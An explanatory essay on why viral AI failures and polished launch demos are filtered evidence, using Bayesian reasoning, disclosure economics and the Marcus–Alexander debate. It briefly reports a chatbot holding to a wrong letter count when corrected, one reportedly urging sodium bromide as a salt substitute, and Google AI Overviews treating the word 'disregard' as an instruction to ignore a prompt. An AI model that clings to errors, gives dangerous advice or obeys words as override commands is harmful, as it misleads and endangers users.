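# Viral failures of frontier AI models as selected evidence

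## How AI failures become public evidence

On September 13, 2026, a content creator who posts as Husk shared a video in which he asks OpenAI's ChatGPT how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". The chatbot's voice mode spells the word out, answers three, and does not change its answer when he objects that there are four.

Viral failures are widely shared examples of an AI model getting wrong something that most people find easy. Critics of AI cite them as evidence that the technology is weaker than its makers claim, while the makers publish the most striking things their models have done. In both cases, someone chose the example because of what it shows, so a person who sees only these examples can't tell how often the model gets similar tasks right.

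### Models, prompts and versions

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The prompt is what the user puts in, such as a question, an instruction, a picture or a spoken sentence. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given date, so a model doesn't remain one for long. GPT-6 Astra is a frontier model today. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* covers its launch by OpenAI in September 2026.

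Developers replace their models every few months, often keeping the product's name, and a single product may send different questions to different models. "ChatGPT got it wrong" therefore doesn't identify which version failed. In the "seventeen" video, for example, the chatbot gives its underlying model as GPT-6. But Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reports that an OpenAI employee told Husk that voice mode still ran an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger one but had not done so in this case. Landymore objects, fairly, that few users will know this. The clip is therefore decent evidence about a product people use, but much weaker evidence about the best model OpenAI had. The same article also concludes that chatbots remain "as prone as ever" to botching simple questions, but supporting that claim would require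 putting the same questions to older and newer models. Corrections also spread poorly. The Poke's *This hilarious video of ChatGPT's struggle to spell 'Seventeen'* (2026), a humour site's write-up from eight days after the clip, reprints a joke whose author sides with "gpt 6".

The same prompt can get different answers on different runs, even from the same model version. A language model builds its answer one token (a chunk of text, often several letters long) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and chat products usually draw from those probabilities at random instead of always taking the likeliest. An unusual draw early on can change the rest of the answer. The answer also depends on earlier turns of the conversation and on instructions, hidden from the user, that the developer places before the user's words. Chen (2023), in *How it's Made*, a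 Google page about prompting the company's Gemini model, mentions a similar inconsistency in a game where the model had to track a ball under three cups. Swapping two empty cups sometimes led the model to make a mistake and sometimes didn't, though Chen doesn't say how often.

A failure rate is the share of attempts on a stated set of prompts that a model gets wrong, whereas a screenshot records a single attempt. If a model fails a prompt once in fifty tries on average and a thousand people each try it once, about twenty will have a failure to post.

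### From a wrong answer to a news story

Users find some AI failures by accident. On May 22, 2026, people who typed "disregard" into Google's search box got a chatbot's reply that it would ignore the previous prompt, instead of the usual dictionary definition. The reply came from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates with a language model and places above its search results. One user posted it on X. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) then tested other words and found similar trouble with "remember", "ignore" and "forget", though most words still got their definitions. Techlusive's *Why Google 'disregarded' the word 'disregard'* (2026) reports that the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster posted the real definition beside a screenshot, users turned the failure into a meme, and by the next morning most people no longer got the odd reply.

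Some of those who joined in were complaining that Google pushes AI too hard, but the failure would probably have spread without them. Someone found it through an ordinary search, users shared it as a joke, and reporters wrote about it because people were talking about it. It took longer to establish which software was at fault. Shrivastava (2026), in *Google AI Overviews glitch misreads search queries as commands*, reports speculation that the failure was caused by updates to AI Mode, the conversational part of search, where Google had just introduced a new model. Google denied that these updates were the cause.

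Other failures surface because people look for them. In May 2024, days after Google released AI Overviews to all its American users, screenshots spread of advice to eat one small rock a day and to mix glue into pizza sauce. Google's blog post *AI Overviews* said that practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before those screenshots, and that the company had seen new searches "seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results". Google had every reason to say so, but its explanation of the rocks answer holds up well. Hardly any web page treats the question seriously, and AI Overviews drew on a satirical article that a geological software firm had republished. The firm confirmed that the search engine was citing it.

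The post is less helpful on how often the summaries were wrong. Google says it found content that broke its policies on less than one in every 7 million unique queries where a summary appeared, but those policies cover harmful material, and a summary can be quite wrong without violating them. On accuracy, Google says only that the summaries did about as well as an older search feature, and gives no number. Google could have measured and published a failure rate, which the people sharing screenshots didn't have.

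Once people share an AI failure as a joke, critics may draw a conclusion from it. Bored Panda's *57 Times AI Was Confidently Wrong In The Funniest Way Possible* draws on r/stupidAI, which Bored Panda describes as a forum where the disillusioned share screenshots that make them doubt AI will take over the world any time soon. When models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, people on LinkedIn shared the exchange as proof that human-level AI was nowhere near. Others pointed out that models answered the same question correctly when its words were in a different order.

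Audiences probably do more than critics to select which AI failures become public. The BBC wrote in *Glue pizza and eat rocks* that nobody knows how many searches the system got right "because they're less funny to share on social media".

*Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025), an essay by a human-computer interaction researcher, gives the fullest account of why wrong answers are worth sharing. Sarkar calls an answer superficially correct if it is true, and discursively correct if it serves the conversation for which the asker wanted it. People who ask a search engine how many rocks to eat aren't looking for dietary advice. They have heard about the absurd answer and want to see it for themselves. That makes the absurd answer discursively correct, while the sensible answer, "none", would spoil the fun. The fun also depends on an imagined dupe, someone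 naive enough to put glue on a pizza, whom the people in the conversation invent together and distance themselves from.

Sarkar argues that a query can become widely shared only if it fails reliably, since otherwise people who try it at home have nothing to show. If so, a failure that many people have reproduced was not limited to a single run, and that exact wording probably had a high failure rate while it was popular. Similar questions may not fail, though, as Sarkar notes that slight changes to a prompt often make the mistake disappear. And a video that people merely repost, like the one about "seventeen", can spread without anyone reproducing the failure.

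The essay is an interpretation and contains no measurements. Sarkar guesses that "probably zero" of the later searchers needed the answer, which is surely close for the rocks query and wrong for "disregard". He also expects, charitably by his own account, that most people can tell a viral joke from the actual state of the technology. He advises researchers to stop presenting these answers as examples of AI failure, partly because they crowd out serious ones, and describes a workshop talk on responsible AI that was little more than a string of funny screenshots. The worry about crowding out is reasonable, but his argument doesn't show that it is simply a mistake to treat such answers as failures. The asker's motive explains how the example reached the public but has no bearing on whether the model got the question wrong.

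Journalists then choose which of these failures to report, and they also look for new ones. Fortune (2024) printed a version of the rocks answer that came from a reporter's query. The BBC mentions another reporter who asked whether gasoline would cook spaghetti faster and was told no, then given a recipe for spaghetti with gasoline. Google called the circulating answers "isolated examples" from very uncommon queries, while the BBC's view was that a search tool has to handle odd questions too. These positions are compatible, because Google was talking about how often the tool fails and the BBC about the range of questions it should handle.

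Indicator, a newsletter on digital deception, is unusually open about how it chose the entries for its list of notable AI failures from 2025. It begins by noting that errors are often funny, and says it excluded deliberate misuse and harms, such as self-harm, that have less to do with accuracy. The remaining entries vary widely. A chatbot that reportedly encouraged a user to replace table salt with sodium bromide, a toxic substitute, appears a few lines from a false statistic about Gouda cheese. Readers can't tell from such a list how often AI fails, or how badly.

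### How a developer's demonstration travels

The Gouda statistic came from a Super Bowl advertisement that Google made for Gemini. Developers choose carefully what to show in such material, and they do most of the filtering themselves. Their choices usually work in their favour, though they sometimes choose badly.

Google's launch video for Gemini is the best-documented case. The video, released in December 2023, shows a person drawing, talking and moving objects while the model seems to watch and reply aloud in real time. The BBC reported in *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* that Gemini had received neither speech nor video. Google had filmed the person's hands first, then given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. For example, the model worked out that a rubber duck was made of rubber because someone had typed that the duck squeaks.

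Google disclosed much of this on Chen's page on the day of the launch, but probably few of the video's viewers read it. For the cup trick, the page shows that the demonstrator gave Gemini a format for recording the ball's position, worked through two swaps as examples, and only then asked about a third. According to the page, the trick doesn't always work. The trade magazine Assembly wrote that Google had "edited together successful responses". This editing selects the evidence, because viewers see the runs that worked and can't tell how many others there were.

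Sissie Hsiao, then a Google vice president, said the film was "completely real" and that all the prompts and responses were real too, apart from some shortening, Fortune (2023) reported. She was partly right, because Gemini did produce the answers. But in the film the user asks for a game idea and the model appears to invent one about guessing countries on a map, whereas the prompt that Google published already contains the rules, with an example of a right answer and a wrong one. Besides selecting successes, Google staged the film by presenting stills and typed text as a live conversation, so even a viewer who fully allowed for cherry-picking would have come away with a wrong idea of what the model could do.

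Later launches have offered purer cases. In OpenAI's demonstrations of GPT-6 Astra, as Live Science describes them, Astra laid out circuit boards and turned 3D models into game-like environments. The announcement also included praise from a legal software company. The headline score was the higher of two genuine results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Astra scored 99.9% using a type of harness (the software that connects a model to a test) that rival developers couldn't use, and 62.7% using the benchmark's neutral harness.

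A company at least has a name and an obvious interest, and it could publish the number of attempts, whereas the crowd that made the rocks answer famous has no record of how many there were.

### Filtered evidence and false evidence

Filtered evidence is true evidence that reaches us because someone chose it for what it shows. Someone who forwards a screenshot because it is funny filters evidence just as a marketing department does, even without intending to persuade anyone. A real screenshot of the rocks answer accurately shows what Google's search engine displayed, but a reader would be mistaken to conclude from it that the search engine regularly recommends eating rocks, because the reader hasn't seen all the searches that nobody posted.

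Viral screenshots can also be fake. According to Google, a "very large number" of those from May 2024 were, including answers about smoking while pregnant, leaving dogs in cars, and depression. Live Science's *Google's AI tells users to add glue to their pizza* had called one answer about depression particularly egregious because it appeared to suggest jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. Google says the reported answers on depression never appeared. It advised people who doubted a screenshot to run the search themselves. That is a sound check on the first day, but it becomes less reliable after the company changes the system, as Google soon did.

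Some screenshots fall between genuine and forged because they show real output that a user coaxed from the model under conditions the reader can't see. Business Today's *Google Gemini's KFC conversation takes an awkward turn* looks at an exchange with more than 14.7 million views, in which Gemini appears to respond angrily to a user who keeps asking why KFC is called KFC. The outlet asked Gemini whether it could ever talk like that, but concedes that Gemini's denial proves nothing. It adds that people can edit screenshots and can steer a chatbot's tone with earlier prompts and settings.

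The remedy for forged and coaxed screenshots is to authenticate them with the full conversation, the settings, the model version and the date. Authentication doesn't remove the selection, because somebody still chose to pass the failure on. How far an authenticated failure should change a reader's opinion of the model, after allowing for that selection, depends partly on how long such failures last. The "disregard" failure was mostly repaired within a day, and a mistake that survived several generations of models would mean something different. Most people know that a company shows its best work, but only experiments on people can settle whether they make the same allowance for a critic's favourite example, or for a joke that nobody in particular selected.

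## How much a selected failure should change a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Suppose a reader thinks that a model is either weak or strong and has no idea which, so the odds are 1 to 1. The reader then sees the model fail. To get the new odds, the reader multiplies the old ones by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other:

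new odds of "weak" = old odds × (chance of the evidence if weak ÷ chance of the evidence if strong)

Suppose the weak model fails one easy prompt in 20 and the strong one fails one in 1,000. The weak model is then 50 times as likely to fail an easy prompt picked at random. If a reader starts with even odds on which model it is, one such failure moves the odds to 50 to 1, and the reader should be about 98% sure that the model is weak.

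That is a huge change for one mistake, and it is correct only if whoever picked the prompt did so without regard to the answer. A viral failure reaches the reader because the model failed, so the reader learns only that somebody found a failure and shared it, which may be nearly as likely with a strong model as with a weak one.

### Taking the reporting procedure into account

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses a coin to show how much a speaker's policy for choosing what to report matters. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips regardless of the results, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, bringing them to 8 to 1. If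 the speaker's policy is to report all the heads and only the heads, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. Because the announcement is the same in both cases, the listener has to consider how likely a speaker with a given policy was to make it.

The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize. The host opens door 2, which is empty, and offers a switch to door 3. Suppose he knows where the prize is and always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick. If the prize is behind door 3, he was certain to open door 2. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others, so the chance of his opening door 2 was only half. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 in favour of switching. But if he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally good,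 and if he offers a switch only to contestants who have already picked the prize, switching always loses.

In *Updating Probabilities* (2003), Grünwald and Halpern asked when people can safely ignore how a report reached them and simply rule out whatever it contradicts. This shortcut works if the report is equally probable in every possible situation in which it would be true, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. The usual Monty Hall host breaks the condition. Of the two situations in which the car isn't behind door 2, he is certain to open that door in one and has a 50% chance of opening it in the other. Grünwald and Halpern prove that in puzzles of this type, no way of choosing which door to open could make the shortcut right for both of the doors the host might open. The condition is guaranteed to hold only when the possible reports don't overlap, so that exactly one of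 them would be true whatever the facts are. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) explains that the mistake lies in using a list of possibilities too simple to include how one came to hear the report, rather than in updating on the report itself.

A tester who picks one question in advance and promises to publish the answer either way meets the condition, since "it passed" and "it failed" can't both be true. A critic who tries 1,000 prompts and publishes one of the failures does not. If a weak model gets a particular prompt wrong, it will have failed about 50 of the 1,000, so a critic who picks a failure at random publishes this one about 2% of the time. If a strong model gets the same prompt wrong, it will have few or no other failures, and the critic publishes this one about 63% of the time. The weak model is still 50 times as likely to fail this prompt, but the critic is about 32 times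 less likely to publish that failure when it occurs, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.6.

### Searching until something fails

The same number comes out of a simpler calculation, which needs no assumption about how the critic chooses among failures. If a model fails a share p of prompts, it gets any one of them right with probability 1 − p, and it gets N independent prompts all right with probability (1 − p)^N. So a critic who tries N prompts finds at least one failure with probability

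1 − (1 − p)^N

For the weak model p is 0.05, and for the strong one it is 0.001. A reader who starts at 50%, knows N, and learns only that the critic found a failure should update as follows.

| Prompts tried | Chance of finding a failure, weak model | Chance of finding a failure, strong model | Likelihood ratio for "weak" | Belief in "weak" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 98% |
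| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% | 10.4 | 91% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63.2% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 1.00005 | 50% |

After 100 prompts, the weak model has almost surely failed at least once and the strong one usually hasn't, so a failure is still good evidence that the model is the weak one. By 1,000 prompts, the strong model has probably failed too. The evidence weakens as N approaches one divided by the strong model's failure rate, which here is 1,000. A critic who tries many more prompts than that will find a failure to post with either model.

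Readers seldom know N. Suppose the critic is equally likely to have tried one prompt or 1,000. Bayes' rule averages the chances of finding a failure across these two cases, not the ratios. On average, the critic finds a failure 52.5% of the time with the weak model and 31.7% of the time with the strong one, so the ratio is about 1.7, much closer to the 1.6 for 1,000 prompts than to the 50 for one. Because a single prompt rarely produces a failure, a critic who has found one is about 97% likely to have tried 1,000. Readers who can't tell how many prompts a critic tried should generally assume that it was many.

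When a failure comes from the general public, N is the number of relevant questions that everyone asked. OpenAI's published message volumes give a rough idea of N. The highest company figure is more than 3 billion ChatGPT messages a day, which Reporter.gr's *OpenAI* attributes to CNBC. Feedough, a business site, dates that figure to August 2025. Observador's *ChatGPT recebe mais de 2,5 mil milhões de pedidos diariamente* (2025) had reported 2.5 billion that July, and Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* still treats this lower number as the latest official one. Today's volume is probably higher than both, because OpenAI had about 700 million users when it gave the 3 billion figure and, according to CTV News, has since reported more than a billion across its products.

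Most of those messages aren't easy questions with answers that anyone can check. Suppose one in 100 is, or 30 million a day. The weak model would then fail 1.5 million times a day and the strong one 30,000 times. Even a model that failed one easy question in a million would fail 30 times a day. A model would need a failure rate of about one in 43 million to have an even chance of getting through a day without a failure. Using 2.5 billion messages instead of 3 billion doesn't materially change these results.

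So the fact that some ChatGPT user has found a failure can't help anyone tell these two models apart. The number of different failures in circulation might help a little, because the weak model would produce 50 times as many. But people share only the few that amuse them, and the stronger model's 30,000 failures a day are already far more than enough to supply those.

### What a critic's silence is worth

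Finding no failures in 1,000 tries is much stronger evidence than finding one. The strong model has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 prompts without a mistake, while the weak model has less than one chance in a billion billion. A critic who tries 1,000 prompts and reports no failures has therefore given almost conclusive evidence that the model isn't the weak one.

Conservation of expected evidence, Yudkowsky's name for a rule that follows from probability theory, links the two cases. Under this rule, the average of a person's possible later beliefs, weighted by their probability, equals the present belief. Before the critic reports, a reader who gives "weak" a 50% chance should expect a failure with a probability of 81.6%, the average of the 100% chance if the model is weak and the 63.2% chance if it isn't. If the critic reports a failure, the belief in "weak" rises to 61.3%.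 The other 18.4% of the time, the critic finds nothing and the belief drops to practically zero. The second outcome adds almost nothing to the weighted average, which is therefore 81.6% × 61.3%, or 50%, the reader's original belief.

People often break the rule by lowering their opinion of a model after every new failure but not raising it after a week without one. They know before they search that their opinion can only fall, so they should have lowered it already, and a new failure would then hardly change it.

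In practice, silence from critics is harder to interpret, because they don't usually announce which models they failed to break, and a quiet week may only mean that they were busy. Their silence is useful evidence only when readers know that they looked, roughly how long they searched, and that a failure would have become public.

### A developer's best attempt

The same arithmetic applies to demonstrations, with successes in place of failures. If a task is hard, such as building a working game from a single request, the weak model might succeed in 1% of attempts and the strong one in 50%. At those rates, a success on one unselected attempt favours "strong" by a ratio of 50.

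Suppose the developer makes 100 attempts and shows the best. The strong model is almost certain to succeed at least once, but the weak model has a 63.4% chance of doing so too. The ratio falls from 50 to about 1.6, so the reader's belief in "strong" should rise from 50% to only 61%. Choosing from 100 attempts weakens the developer's evidence as much as choosing from 1,000 weakened the critic's, because the weak model succeeds once in 100 attempts while the strong one fails once in 1,000 prompts.

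By this measure a polished launch video and a viral blunder deserve about the same treatment.

### What stays informative after selection

Selected failures are still some evidence, since a ratio of 1.6 is small but above 1. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it" to dismiss whatever one dislikes. The blogger dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that convincing arguments for many false claims are hard to find, so even a hired arguer who produces one has supplied some evidence. A critic can also report more than the fact that the model failed.

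The most useful thing a critic can add is the number of failures found. A reader who knows only that the critic tried 1,000 prompts and found at least one failure should raise their belief that the model is weak to 61%. If the critic adds that there was only one failure, the reader should become almost certain that the model is strong, because exactly one failure in 1,000 is typical of the strong model and almost impossible for the weak one. Fifty failures should make the reader just as certain that the model is weak. The count begins to favor the weak model at 13 failures.

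Some critics publish every example they try. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, a 2022 essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tried roughly 150 examples on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and 14 on DALL-E 2, its image generator, and posted all of them. They chose prompts that probed suspected weak spots, so the share the models got wrong doesn't measure how often they fail in ordinary use. But readers can see everything the two tried, which most launch videos don't allow.

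The length of the search is also evidence about the model, even without a full count. A critic's remark that a failure took all afternoon to find counts in the model's favour. If the critic stops at the first failure and it comes on the nth prompt, the ratio for "weak" is 50 × (0.95 ÷ 0.999)^(n−1). A first failure on the tenth prompt gives a ratio of about 32. On the 79th prompt the ratio is about 1, and on the 200th the evidence favours "strong" by about 440 to 1.

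Running the failed prompt again gives fresh evidence if the tester reports every run, because nobody chose the new runs for their results. If the prompt fails 18 times out of 20, the mistake is stable, but if it fails only once, the original failure was an unlucky run. The repeat rate will tend to look milder than the original result because cases picked for an extreme result tend to look less extreme when measured again, an effect called regression to the mean. Repeats only measure how the model handles that one prompt. To find out how it handles that type of question, the tester would have to write a batch of new versions before running any of them, then report all the results.

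How easy the failed task was may matter most. Suppose a small child could do one in ten of the tasks the weak model fails, but only one in 100 of those the strong model fails. The weak model then makes a childish mistake once in 200 prompts and the strong one once in 100,000. Over 1,000 prompts, the weak model will almost certainly make at least one, while the strong model has only a 1% chance of doing so. Even when a critic has searched through 1,000 prompts, a childish mistake is therefore about 100 times as likely to turn up if the model is weak as if it is strong.

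If the same critic would have published a childish mistake had he found one, but reports only a milder one, that favours "strong" by about 94 to 1. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, a note on Gwern.net, makes the general point that when readers know an opponent has picked his best argument, a weak one can rightly leave them more confident in the view he opposes.

These figures depend on the invented shares, and people are poor judges of what should be easy for a language model. Still, a selected failure remains strong evidence when a strong model would be unlikely to produce a similar failure anywhere in the whole search.

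### Where the formula is too simple

The formula treats the critic's prompts as independent, but a critic who has spotted a weakness tries dozens of variations on it, and these tend to pass or fail together. If 1,000 prompts consist of ten ideas, each in 100 near-identical wordings, the critic has in effect made only ten tries. A failure is then more informative than the raw count suggests, with a ratio of about 40 instead of 1.6.

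A failure is less informative when a skilled critic went looking for it, because experienced critics know where models tend to fail. Suppose the strong model fails one in 1,000 ordinary easy prompts but one in 50 of the easy prompts that a practised critic thinks up. Then 100 of the critic's prompts will produce at least one failure 87% of the time, so the weak model, however bad, can be at most about 1.15 times as likely to produce one. For professional critics, choosing prompts well probably matters more than trying many, because they are good at finding failures.

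Some critics don't fix the number of attempts, N, in advance and keep trying until the model fails. With enough attempts they will find a failure in any imperfect model, so the likelihood ratio for "they found one" is 1, and only how many attempts they needed is informative.

A real model could also have any failure rate, not just one of two. A failure found in N tries is strong evidence against rates far below one in N, but it hardly distinguishes between rates well above that. If a model fails only one easy prompt in a million, for example, a search of 1,000 prompts has just a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so finding one is strong evidence against that rate. It does not help distinguish a model that fails one prompt in 100 from a model that fails one in 20.

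### When interested parties reveal the truth

The critic knows how many prompts it took and the developer knows how many attempts, but neither has to disclose the number. Economists have studied whether a reader without this information can still infer the truth. In the simplest model, from Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has N pieces of data about a product's quality and earns a larger commission the more the buyer purchases. He can conceal any of the data but can't misreport it. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant.

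A salesman discloses his data because the buyer assumes the worst about anything he leaves out. If he has excellent data, he reveals it so that the buyer won't group him with the mediocre. Only the others then stay silent, so those with the best data among them have reason to disclose too. This continues until only salesmen with the worst data are silent.

Milgrom's own proof is shorter and relies on conservation of expected evidence. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he withholds data only if that leaves the buyer's estimate at least as high as the full data would support. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. But the estimates a buyer forms from reports must have the same average as those the full data would support, because both average to the buyer's estimate before any report. Since the averages match and the buyer's estimates are never too low, they can never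 be too high either.

On this reasoning, a developer who measures a failure rate and keeps it private deserves some suspicion. When Google defended its AI Overviews in 2024 without giving an accuracy figure, readers could reasonably guess that the figure was poor. The inference is weaker than in Milgrom's model because a company might withhold even a low failure rate, knowing that any rate above zero makes a bad headline.

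Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable fact reported. A launch demonstration resembles this, and so does a critic's screenshot, except that the critic picks the least favourable facts. But the buyer in the model still knows how many facts the salesman has. Milgrom mentions the case where the buyer can't verify that number and calls it a promising approach, but doesn't explore it. Anyone looking at a viral failure is in that position.

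Competition between interested parties can partly make up for a reader's lack of sophistication. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition, and that it generally isn't enough for one who isn't. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication. The key condition, as summarised by the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, who later built on this work, is that whatever the truth is, somebody who can prove it must want it known.

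The rivalry between critics and developers can protect a naive reader. Someone who sees one failure and one demonstration, and takes both at face value, multiplies the odds by 50 in one direction and by 50 in the other, which leaves them even. A sophisticated reader who knows about the 1,000 prompts and the 100 attempts uses a factor of 1.6 each way and also ends at even odds. The naive reader avoids a serious mistake if both sides reach them and the two ratios are similar, but neither reader has learned which model it is.

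That requires a published failure rate. If the rate is low, the developer will want it known and can prove it, but critics who want a high rate known may not be able to measure it. Marcus complains that OpenAI promised him access to GPT-3 in 2020 and never followed up. He and Davis had to borrow access from others and didn't want to impose, so they ran few tests. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to everyone in November 2021, and access to current models is usually easier, but running and marking thousands of prompts still takes time and money. The users who make most failures famous have no data to disclose, and most of them aren't arguing for either side.

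Yudkowsky also trusts opposed parties less when a question has many sides. He thinks two clever arguers serve almost as well as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, as in his example of a diamond in one of two boxes. How capable a model is must surely count as a many-sided question, since the answer depends on the task, the wording and the version.

### The bet that Alexander refused

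In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that OpenAI had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus responded by offering a bet on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, with the stakes and exact terms to be negotiated. He predicted that he and Davis would still find "lots of examples of failures" in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model was basically the same architecture with more data.

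Alexander refused at once, "since I agree that they will be able to find many problems". He expected GPT-4 to be much better than GPT-3 but still easy to make fail. Marcus also expected it to be easy to make fail, because he thought it would lack any real model of the world. On both views, two experienced critics had a close to 100% chance of finding plenty of failures in a day, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. A neutral onlooker would have learned almost nothing from a win for Marcus about which of them was right.

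A bet on the failure rate might not have distinguished their positions either. Marcus allowed that he and Davis might find "fewer absolute howlers per attempt", and he granted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly. They disagreed about how far the improvement would go. Marcus thought that more data would never give such systems a genuine causal model of the world. Alexander saw no reason why models that kept solving more problems than their predecessors should not eventually solve them all, although he put the chance that scaling alone would be enough near 50%.

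Alexander then offered forecasts that could distinguish the two views. In one, he gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, for instance by beating a ten-year-old at them. Marcus gave no number for this. If someone who shared Marcus's view had said 10%, the arrival of such a model would favour Alexander's view by 6.6 to 1, and its absence by 2030 would favour Marcus's by about 2.6 to 1.

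## What a single failure can and cannot refute

Critics use individual failures to argue for more than a high failure rate. In August 2020, MIT Technology Review published Marcus and Davis's *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a critique built around mistakes by GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. In one prompt, a thirsty person pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, can't smell anything because of a bad cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

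A reader could cite that answer against four claims that an admirer of GPT-3 might make, or in support of a fifth that only a critic would make.

| Claim | What one genuine failure shows | What else a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| The model never errs on easy tasks | The claim is false | Nothing |
| Its failure rate is low | Very little, if someone searched for the failure | A count of failures on prompts fixed in advance |
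| It is able to do the task | It doesn't always do it | Repeated runs, other wordings, other settings |
| It has a working model of the world | That model has a gap, or went unused this time, or doesn't exist | New problems of the same type, with bad luck and odd wording ruled out |
| Systems of its kind will never do the task | Nothing about other systems | A reason why all such systems must fail, and continued failure as they improve |

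Few developers claim that their models never make easy mistakes, so refuting that claim usually achieves little. The claim that a model is able to do a task causes more confusion, because "able" can mean that it sometimes succeeds or that it succeeds reliably enough to be used. A footballer who misses a penalty is still able to score penalties in the first sense, but a pharmacist who misreads one prescription in ten isn't able to do the job in the second.

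Marcus and Davis mainly wanted to know whether GPT-3 had a working model of the world, meaning an internal picture of how things and people behave from which a system can predict what would happen next.

### The argument from classes of failure

In their other examples, GPT-3 suggested sawing the top half off a door to get a table into the living room, and had a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court. Asked where someone's clothes were after a trip to the dry cleaner's, it answered, "I have a lot of clothes." The argument below draws on these examples and on the defence Marcus published in 2022.

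1. Anyone who understands these situations finds the tasks trivial.
2. The failures recur across whole classes of reasoning, including physical, social and biological reasoning and keeping track of objects.
3. When a newer model gets the published examples right, the classes are still easy to break.
4. So these systems lack a model of the world.

The tasks are trivial only if GPT-3 was attempting the same task as the reader. It was continuing a text, and a story that dwells on a head cold and a drink nobody can smell sounds like a story about poison. *GPT 3*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, advises against irrelevant details in prompts because, in human writing, including a detail implies that it matters. Marcus and Davis largely agree about the cause. They say GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" because such phrases often follow such sentences, and they take this as a sign that it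 never thought about juice at all. But the wording of the prompts can't explain every answer. In the table story, GPT-3 suggested sawing off the top half of a door, and it is hard to find a reading of the story in which that would help.

The argument is more than an anecdote because the failures are of six kinds, and one odd phrase could hardly explain them all. But the way Marcus and Davis selected their prompts weakens this argument. They first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those that got reasonable answers, without keeping a record. Their published list therefore covers everything they ran on GPT-3 itself, but not the prompts they dropped earlier. If a model fails one prompt in 20 in each of six areas, someone who tries 100 prompts per area and keeps only the failures has about a 96% chance of finding at least one in every area.

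On repairs, Marcus says that the general phenomenon has to replicate, not the answers to particular strings of text. This is reasonable because developers keep their training data secret, so the published examples may have ended up in it. In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander gave Marcus's GPT-2 examples to a newer model, which got most of them right. To guard against special treatment of those examples, he also tried one similar prompt for each and found no sign that OpenAI had added them by hand, though a single extra prompt per example is a light check.

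A class such as "physical reasoning" also has no clear boundary. A critic can always find a harder physical puzzle and say the class is still unrepaired, and Alexander complains that sceptics do move on to slightly less trivial tasks each time. Marcus replies that his goalposts haven't moved since *Rebooting AI*, the book he and Davis published in 2019. To settle this, the two sides would have to agree beforehand on how hard the problems can be and how low the failure rate must be for the class to count as repaired.

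Alexander mainly objects to Marcus's conclusion. He accepts that people may have some kind of intelligence that GPT models will never have, but says that none of Marcus's examples "speak to that hidden quality". A larger model of the same type soon gets them right, and on Marcus's view that model has no more understanding than the last one. The tasks therefore can't have required understanding.

He also concedes that fixing a failure doesn't prove that a system understands. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that responds to users by following simple rules, doesn't keep track of where it is in a conversation. If a user types "Hello" an hour in, it says "Hello" back and tries to start again. A programmer could easily fix that in an ELIZA 2.0, and people could still justifiably say it had nothing like human intelligence.

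The concession is sound, but Alexander's objection is slightly too strong, because a failure is still some evidence that a system lacks a model of the world. Suppose systems without a world model fail a given prompt half the time. If systems with one fail it 1% of the time, a failure on an unselected prompt is 50 times as likely from a system without a world model as from a system with one. If odd wording makes even systems with a world model fail a quarter of the time, the failure is only twice as likely from a system without one. Failures in many classes add little evidence if the same odd style of prompt caused them all.

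### Knowing something and showing it

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a long-standing distinction from linguistics and psychology to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" even though they know the past tense of "swim". Those who never learned Mandarin also fail to understand it, but that failure reflects missing knowledge.

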